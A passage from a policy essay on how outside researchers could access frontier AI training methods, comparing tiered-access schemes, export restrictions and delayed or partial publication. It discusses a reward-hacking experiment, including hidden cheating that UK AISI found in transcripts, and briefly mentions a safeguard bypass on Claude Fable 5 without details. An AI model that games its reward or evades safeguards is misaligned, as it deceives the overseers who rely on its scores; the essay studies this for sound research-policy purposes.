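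Bucknall and Trager recommend research APIs that would allow fine-tuning, keep old model versions available and provide information about training. Researchers would get more sensitive access as they earned trust, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide each case. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* similarly suggests special logins for researchers and having a neutral third party make some of the decisions.

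Bucknall and Trager listed training data, intermediate snapshots and details of the training process among the things researchers might need. But they thought developers should share sensitive training information only with the most trusted researchers, who could not pass it on and might be unable to publish results that relied on it. Their list has no separate entry for reinforcement learning environments, which mattered much less in 2023.

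### What current programmes share

Most access programmes in 2026 cover finished models. Anthropic's Glasswing programme let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, mainly for defensive computer security. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, considers how evaluation companies and independent researchers could safely access closed models and systems. A few arrangements also cover the material used to make a model.

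| Arrangement | Who gets access | What they get | Does it include training methods, data or environments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Glasswing | Selected organisations | Use of a model | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Four assessors | Varies; Apollo was promised training data and checkpoints | Partly |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and experts the Commission appoints | Records of training methods, models and source code | Yes, for enforcement |
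| Yudelson and Ivanov's reward-hacking study | People who ask the researchers | Full environment code | Yes |

None of these lets a university apply, on published terms, to study a frontier developer's training environments. Only the last is for general research, and access depends on two people responding to emailed requests.

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between employees' and outsiders' access to models may widen, and calls for the safety community to make closing it a top priority. Equal access would help with a lot of testing, but it would not reveal how the models were trained.

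### Genetic records and platform data

Other fields have more experience giving researchers access to sensitive data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run dbGaP, a controlled-access database of genetic and health records, since 2007. Only senior researchers can apply, and an official at their institution must also sign the application. A committee then checks that the project fits what the DNA donors agreed to. By the NIH's count in 2014, 2,221 investigators had gained access to 304 studies through dbGaP, leading to 924 publications.

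The EU's Digital Services Act is newer and more adversarial. Article 40 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers internal data for studying "systemic risks", such as harm to elections. National regulators decide which researchers qualify.

| Decision | NIH genetic database | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to admit | Senior researchers with their institution's backing | Researchers at a research organisation, independent of commercial interests |
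| What they see | Individual genetic and health records | Internal data relevant to a systemic risk |
| Where they use it | Secure systems at their institution or in an approved cloud | On terms the regulator sets |
| What they publish | Results, but no individual records | Results, free to read, within privacy and confidentiality limits |

The European process, which opened in October 2025, has been slow to start. It had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access.

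Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were on a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the process opened, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the request about 80 working days later, on February 19, 2026 (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don’t succeed*). It found that the application failed five of seven conditions, including security, independence from commercial interests and the justification for the data.

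The team even failed to prove they were researchers. All three worked at Dutch universities, but some of their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose opinion turned out not to be binding. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and still support the scheme, but describe it as a legal procedure with a far heavier burden of proof than an ordinary grant application.

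Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that after approval the platform can appeal or ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. A researcher who gets the data can still lose access later.

Some of the delay is probably temporary, since regulators and researchers are learning a new procedure. But Ireland is responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), so one authority handles most of the work. An established body can manage more. France's committee on statistical confidentiality handles nearly 750 requests a year and gives access to 579 administrative sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*.

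The Act may now also apply to an AI service. Bruns (2026) noted in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a September 2026 conference report, that ChatGPT had been newly designated as a search engine, so researchers might be able to request some of OpenAI's internal data. They would have to connect the request to a systemic risk in the EU, though, and the Act lets companies ask for changes to protect trade secrets. OpenAI would very likely contest a request for a training recipe.

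### A university team and the reward-hacking experiment

The two-by-two experiment on reward hacking is a good test of what tiered access could do for alignment research. Suppose a university team wanted to run it by training Olmo 3, an open model, and Claude, a closed one, in both public and production environments.

The team would have to run all four combinations, including those with published results, because the conditions must match. At the earlier estimate of three runs per combination, that makes 12 runs. The team could do only three by itself, by training Olmo in UK AISI's public environments. The other nine need Claude, Anthropic's production environments or both.

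For those nine runs, the team would need a Claude checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, Anthropic's tasks and scoring programs, and enough detail about the algorithm to use the same settings on both models. It would also need to read the transcripts, because scores alone would not have revealed the hidden cheating that UK AISI found.

Anthropic's main risk would be a rival getting a copy of the environments and training its own model on tasks that took Anthropic a lot of work to build. Leaked transcripts would expose many of these tasks too. The trained Olmo models would also be sensitive, because they would have learned skills from the environments and a rival could train another model on their answers. Claude's weights are worth more than any of this, but the team could train Claude through a service without getting a copy of them.

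The safest workable arrangement would combine Shevlane's two suggestions. The team would write and debug its code using UK AISI's environments, then send it to Anthropic to run. Bucknall and Trager describe a similar proposal from the nonprofit OpenMined, in which auditors develop code on mock parts of an AI system before applying it remotely to the real one. Three or four named team members would read the transcripts on locked-down computers at Anthropic or a secure centre.

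Researchers could export the scores, the spread between runs and a selection of transcripts from which Anthropic had removed the task text, but the trained models would stay on Anthropic's systems. Europe's planned health-data system will work in much the same way, with researchers analysing records on the holder's secure systems and officials checking the exported results.

The team could publish its full design and all its results, including unfavourable ones. Anthropic might be embarrassed if they showed that Claude is unusually prone to misalignment, but avoiding embarrassment has nothing to do with protecting its environments.

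The university team would still have to trust that Anthropic had supplied the environments it really uses. Researchers have the same difficulty under the Digital Services Act, because platforms supply the data about their own risks. According to Alliancy, Victor Alamercery, a European Commission official, recommends cross-checking that data against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. No comparable records exist for training environments, but an embedded evaluator with access to the training logs could compare the logs with the environments the team received.

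### Who could check the result

If the team found that Claude became misaligned in both kinds of environment and Olmo in neither, other researchers could criticise the design and the statistics, but neither they nor the paper's peer reviewers could repeat nine of the 12 runs. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect the same problem with sensitive platform data, because contracts will prevent researchers from sharing it outside their teams. They suggest that such work may need new forms of peer review.

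Anthropic could admit a second team to repeat the experiment if it had kept the checkpoint and environments unchanged. The NIH database already allows this kind of checking because another qualified group can request the same records. But the same gatekeeper would have screened both teams, so they may overlook the same things.

Some useful checks are also hard to propose in advance. Shao and colleagues exposed the weakness of many Qwen results by trying published methods on other models. A scheme that approves one stated project at a time makes it harder to follow up a hunch like that.

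Waiting for approval can also delay research. UK AISI published its replication about four months after Anthropic's paper, and Goanta and Iamnitchi waited almost that long for a refusal. If access to training environments had required a similar wait, UK AISI would have received permission to start at about the time it actually published.

### Who bears the cost

Small institutions would find it hardest to apply. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve their university's data protection, information security, data management and legal staff from the start. Universities that work together also need contracts that settle who is liable for a security breach. A small university may have to learn how to do all this for a single application, while a large one can spread the work over many projects.

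Richer groups also get more out of access once they have it. Marie Zins, of France's data protection authority, warned in November 2026 that the best-funded teams could benefit most from Europe's health-data system. Data holders may charge for preparing the records, and researchers must also pay for staff and computing. An AI training experiment would probably need much more computing than a typical study of health records.

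Students would lose time and independence. The NIH does not let graduate students apply in their own name, although they can work under an approved researcher. A master's student with one year for a project would spend almost a third of it waiting in a queue like the one in Ireland. A doctoral student might get access but later find that the most interesting chapter of the thesis is confidential.

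Researchers without an institution might not get access at all. The Digital Services Act requires applicants for internal data to belong to a research organisation, and a similar rule in alignment research could exclude people who do good work on short fellowships or small grants. Some researchers at MATS, for example, may have no university to sign a security agreement.

Critics also worry that a company that chooses its own researchers can reject someone who has attacked it in public and cite security, and the applicant couldn't find out whether that was the real reason. There's little evidence on how often this happens, but academics who want to be invited back could become cautious in what they write, as METR and Redwood Research did in their Hugging Face report. Under the Digital Services Act, the regulator chooses the researchers, so a critic of TikTok doesn't need TikTok's approval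 to apply.

### Foreign researchers and the June 2026 export order

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

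Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The letter gave no details, and Anthropic considered the problem minor. Tech Policy Press traces the warning to an Amazon researcher, whose finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive.

The government did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department most likely used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often done this for sales of chip technology to particular customers in China, but never so broadly.

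Two weeks later, the department exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions remained for everyone else. The department withdrew them completely on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile.

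For two weeks, some of Anthropic's employees could not legally use models their own company had built. Anthropic had vetted these people when it hired them, but the order excluded them because of their nationality. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lost its promised access to Mythos Preview, while the US companies Cisco and Dragos kept theirs, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

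The June order covered finished models, but a similar order could be worse for research on training methods. The exemption for published information may not cover a method that a developer shares only with approved researchers. Moving a method from open publication to tiered access could therefore create a legal risk for foreign researchers.

Universities might respond by checking researchers' nationalities before assigning them to a project. Greenberg Traurig already advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need nationality-based controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A research group with several foreign doctoral students might choose another topic.

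A rule that took effect on November 19 loosened US policy in one respect by removing the unenforced export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. But the June order restricted models that had not been under export controls before, and it probably relied on a power granted by a 2018 statute, which the new rule did not change, so the department could presumably send another such letter.

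### Terms that would make tiered access fairer

Tiered access makes most sense as a way to open up material that is already secret. Nobody outside Anthropic can study its production environments today, so admitting even two university teams would be an improvement. But anyone can download Olmo 3 without asking, so the same scheme would reduce access to it. A government that replaced publication with tiered access would take access away from nearly everyone.

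Vetting also deters some misuse. Someone who wants an environment for training models to attack computer networks would have to give a real name, find an institution to vouch for them and describe a believable project. A foreign intelligence service could get around the vetting by recruiting an academic, but a criminal group would probably look for an easier source.

A secure computer can keep an environment from leaking, because a researcher can't memorise 100,000 tasks and their scoring programs, but it can't stop a researcher from remembering a simple algorithm like GRPO.

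Better rules could reduce the unfairness without giving up this protection. A gatekeeper could decide by a fixed deadline, give written reasons for each refusal and let applicants correct paperwork without starting again, which would have fixed at least one of Goanta and Iamnitchi's five problems. Appeals should go to people the developer does not pay or appoint. They also have to be cheap, because few universities would go to court over one project.

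Before publication, the developer could have perhaps 30 days to remove specific confidential details, but it could not block a conclusion. Researchers could state what kind of material it had removed and how the cuts affected their evidence. OpenAI has accepted similar terms with Apollo Research, which suggests they are realistic for a commercial developer.

Funding would probably help small institutions most. A levy on frontier developers, or public money, could pay for a shared secure centre with its own computing, security staff and help with applications. France's system already spares researchers from approaching each data holder separately. The centre could also sponsor students and independent researchers, so they would not need a university's signature.

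No university or developer can fix the nationality problem alone, because only the government can decide who needs an export licence. The June 26 exemption could be a model because it covered the foreign employees of approved organisations as a group. A similar standing licence for admitted research teams would let a foreign student join a project without the risk of suddenly losing access.

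## Delayed and partial publication

Tiered access gives a method to only some researchers. A developer can instead publish the method to everyone later, or publish it now with parts left out. The fullest guidance on these practices comes from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, universities and civil society groups.

Researchers can delay publication in several ways. In a timed release, they announce a publication date in advance. In a delayed release, they wait until they are satisfied that protections are in place. In an evented release, they wait for something to happen, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. A timed release may come before protections are ready, while a delayed release can be postponed indefinitely if nobody builds them. Parts removed from a paper may also stay secret permanently unless the researchers commit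 to a release date.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

According to an extract on the technology site Slashdot, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One current researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper's report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who also described stricter vetting.

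Some papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All these articles retell the same newspaper report, so they don't corroborate each other. If the report is right, the policy covered findings that safety researchers would want and that would not help a rival train a better model.

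Google has not published a list of the delayed papers, so outsiders can't tell whether rivals found the same methods in the meantime. It also doesn't seem to have announced any change to the embargo since. In January 2026 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said commercial pressure meant that some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, writes that, by contrast, people at the top AI companies usually tell him secrecy hardly slows progress because staff move between companies so quickly. If they are right, the embargo probably delays universities more than rivals, since few universities can afford to hire those staff.

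### Waiting for a fix

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a product usually tells its maker before telling the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Several experts quoted in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* suggested a similar practice for AI, in which researchers would hold back a harmful result until an effective countermeasure is ready.

In a well-known case of delayed publication, Google's Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017 about processor flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that could let a program read other programs' secrets. Project Zero normally published after 90 days even if there was no fix, but these repairs involved chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies, so the parties agreed to wait until January 9, 2018. Outsiders guessed from public changes to Linux that something was wrong, and the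 companies disclosed the flaws on January 3. By then, patches for the main operating systems were ready or nearly ready.

The delay gave defenders about seven months, but it could not have lasted much longer because two other teams had already found Meltdown independently. The developers of some smaller operating systems heard about the flaws very late or not at all.

Coordinated disclosure works when a known organisation can fix the problem. The Partnership on AI doubts that AI researchers will often know whom to tell. Realistic fake video, for example, exploits human eyesight, so there is no manufacturer to notify. Its inventors could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that. Checking those claims takes resources and could lead to accusations of gatekeeping. The inventors would also struggle to look for the right people without revealing that the technique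 exists.

Researchers can report some discoveries about AI training privately to someone able to fix the problem. If a popular training library were accidentally showing the chain of thought to graders, its maintainers could correct the code before anyone publicised the fault. But if researchers found a cheap method for stripping the safeguards from open-weight models, nobody could recall or patch the copies people had already downloaded. Researchers who waited for a fix might never publish, so they would also need to set a deadline for publication.

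### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse. The company also withheld the training data and training code. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the next nine months.

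| Release | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI used the time for research. With the May release it published a collection of text written by all four models, so that others could build detectors without access to the larger models. It also gave four research organisations early access. In a survey by one of them, Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of text from the three larger models at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

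Other groups replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it was possible. They rebuilt the training data from web pages linked on Reddit, as OpenAI's paper had described, and adapted another project's training code.

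OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5, 2019, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Larger models were already public by then, but the company completed its staged release to give other developers a full test case of the process.

OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. The delay may have prevented misuse, or the model may not have been very dangerous. The company's monitoring of online forums slightly favours the second explanation. Some people there discussed misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and press coverage of the announcement seems to have prompted much of the discussion. However, monitoring public forums reveals little about what governments or organised criminals are doing.

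A leak can also end a staged release early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

### An illustrative model of who waits

Suppose a developer delays publishing a method for *D* months, rivals would rediscover it privately after *R* months, and somebody else would publish it after *P* months. *P* can't be smaller than *R*, because a group has to find the method before publishing it. Rivals get the method after *D* or *R* months, whichever is shorter, while outside researchers get it after *D* or *P* months, whichever is shorter.

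In an invented example with *D* = 12, *R* = 4 and *P* = 10, rivals lose 4 months and researchers lose 10. If the people the developer fears can't rediscover the method and, like researchers, have to wait for someone to publish it, they also lose 10 months.

| Delay | Feared users | Months they lose | Months researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Rediscover the method | 4 | 10 |
| 12 months | Depend on publication | 10 | 10 |
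| 4 months | Either | 4 | 4 |

If the feared users can rediscover the method, a four-month delay holds them back as long as a 12-month one, and researchers wait six months less. But the developer can't observe *R*, because rivals have no reason to announce a private discovery. It can observe *P*, but if it waited for another group's paper, it would learn of the rediscovery six months late in this example and would also lose the credit.

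Which row applies depends mostly on whether the people the developer is worried about have the skill, staff and chips to do their own research, or can hire someone who already knows the method. It also depends on how much the developer has revealed. For example, DeepSeek knew that large-scale reinforcement learning was behind o1 before it built R1. In the GPT-2 case, several research groups could replicate the model, while the people OpenAI saw discussing misuse apparently could not. OpenAI thought states and other well-resourced groups were the most likely to have the means to misuse GPT-2, but a delay would have held them back least.

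The gap between *R* and *P* depends on how many developers keep their methods secret. DeepSeek published its method when it released R1, so outside researchers got a method like o1's soon after a rival did. If every company embargoed its papers, *R* might barely change while *P* grew. Under a legal ban on publication, *P* could last as long as the ban.

The benefit of delaying the feared users by one month, *a*, may differ from the harm of delaying researchers by one month, *c*. If the feared users can rediscover the method, a 12-month publication delay holds them back by 4 months and researchers by 10. The delay is then worthwhile if 4*a* is greater than 10*c*, so *a* has to be more than 2.5 times *c*. If the feared users depend on publication, *a* only has to be greater than *c*.

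A month's delay in publication could be very beneficial if software makers use it to fix a flaw that would let attackers into hospitals. The benefit could be close to zero if no one is preparing a defence, or if the people the delay is meant to hold back are commercial rivals with no harmful plans. The delay does a lot of harm when researchers would have used the method to find a fault in a model that millions of people use, and less when they have equally useful work to do in the meantime.

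### Which parts to leave out

Leaving out parts of a method tends to hurt people replicating a result more than people copying the method. Someone who just wants a working model can replace a missing part with anything that does the same job, but when the aim is to find out whether a claim is true, a substitute may change the answer.

| What the authors leave out | Effect on a copyist | Effect on a replicator |
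|---|---|---|
| Weights of the trained model | Has to pay for training | Can test the method on another model |
| Code for training on hundreds of chips | Has to write it or adapt other code | Can run a small version |
| A dangerous environment, if a harmless one is published | Has to build one | Can test the general claim but not the dangerous skill |
| Exact settings | Has to search for good ones | Can't tell a false claim from a bad setting |
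| Training data | Can often use other data | Can't check whether the data caused the result |
| Number of runs and their random seeds | Loses almost nothing | Can't tell how much of the result was luck |

Omitting the details in the top three rows can slow someone trying to copy a system while still letting researchers replicate the results. The Partnership on AI makes this argument about code, on the grounds that a program that trains a model on one GPU is much less open to misuse than one that scales easily to hundreds. The delay would probably be short for a company with many engineers, as the GPT-3 estimates for Meta suggest.

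Withholding training data or the number of runs does little to stop others from building capable models, but it makes results harder to check. Alibaba's secrecy about Qwen's pretraining data has not stopped other companies from building good maths models, but it has kept researchers from settling the argument about random rewards. Researchers worried about misuse have little reason to hide how many runs they did. For data, the Partnership suggests releasing a small sample so others can evaluate the results, or an encrypted dataset that lets them verify certain traits of the model.

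Even well-chosen omissions can hinder copying without preventing replication only if the claim can be tested in a small or harmless setting. A paper might report that a fault appears only in very large training runs, or only in models trained to attack computer networks. Someone checking the result would then need the same code or environment as someone copying the method, so withholding it would hinder both.

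Authors can also misjudge what is safe to publish. The Partnership imagines a student who reconstructs a whole system from the published parts and releases it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that a finding might be worth suppressing if it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Cutting details from such a paper would achieve little, because others lack the idea itself, which can be as short as GRPO's one-line formula.

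Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends redaction and staged release only in rare cases. It proposes that when reviewers accept a paper but consider it risky, the conference or journal should ask a separate group of experts from several fields how to publish it more safely. It admits that peer reviewers are already overstretched, that a slow process would cause resentment, and that authors might hide risks to avoid rejection. It also acknowledges that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding material for safety or to protect its intellectual property.

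### Who pays for a delay

There is little measured evidence on who loses most from these delays, but it is probably the people with the least time. Ten months is more than a quarter of a three-year doctorate. A student outside the developer might spend those months rediscovering the method, while a student who worked on the delayed paper as an intern could not yet show it to employers. Senior researchers at companies usually keep getting paid while they wait.

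Groups that delay their own work can also lose priority. The Partnership on AI notes that researchers may worry that someone else will publish first while a review holds up their paper. It proposes publishing a cryptographic hash, the kind of digital fingerprint Navaie's code could use for private research plans. Researchers could also deposit the paper with a journal that would confirm the date.

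A hash proves that a document existed, but it doesn't let other researchers cite the contents or employers judge them. The Partnership's other suggestion, which would help students more, is for a conference to review and accept a paper as usual, then hold it until an agreed date. In the meantime, the authors could show employers a record of accepted but unpublished work. Conferences would have to agree to this. The Partnership also worries that talented young researchers will choose employers that let them publish everything, which could draw them away from more careful laboratories.

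When a developer delays publishing its training methods, outside safety teams have to study older models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released two successors by the end of November. If it had published Fable 5's training method after six months, outsiders would have started work on a model that was already two versions behind. Some of their findings would still apply, since developers reuse much of their training from one version to the next. But if they found a new fault, they could warn the developer only after customers had been using the affected models for months.

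### Delay compared with tiered access

Delayed publication avoids most of the administrative burden of tiered access. Nobody has to apply, prove their identity or sign a security agreement, and foreign students get the method on the same day as everyone else. Once the method is published, anyone can check the results. But everyone has to wait until then, including researchers who would clearly have qualified for immediate access under a tiered system.

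Delayed publication may not mean a longer wait in practice than applying for early access. The researchers who applied for TikTok's data waited about 80 working days for a refusal, which is close to the four-month delay in the model. A university with no legal department might do better with guaranteed publication in six months than with an application that could easily fail. But six months is a long time to wait when the fault is in models already on sale, and early access for even a few outside teams would then be worth the paperwork.

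A developer can give some researchers access during the delay, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. This brings back some of the problems of vetting. Solaiman and colleagues report "extensive negotiation" over the terms, and OpenAI chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors would be less afraid of losing it after an unflattering report. A fixed publication date would limit the harm from the board's mistakes, because a researcher it wrongly rejected could still read the method a few months later.
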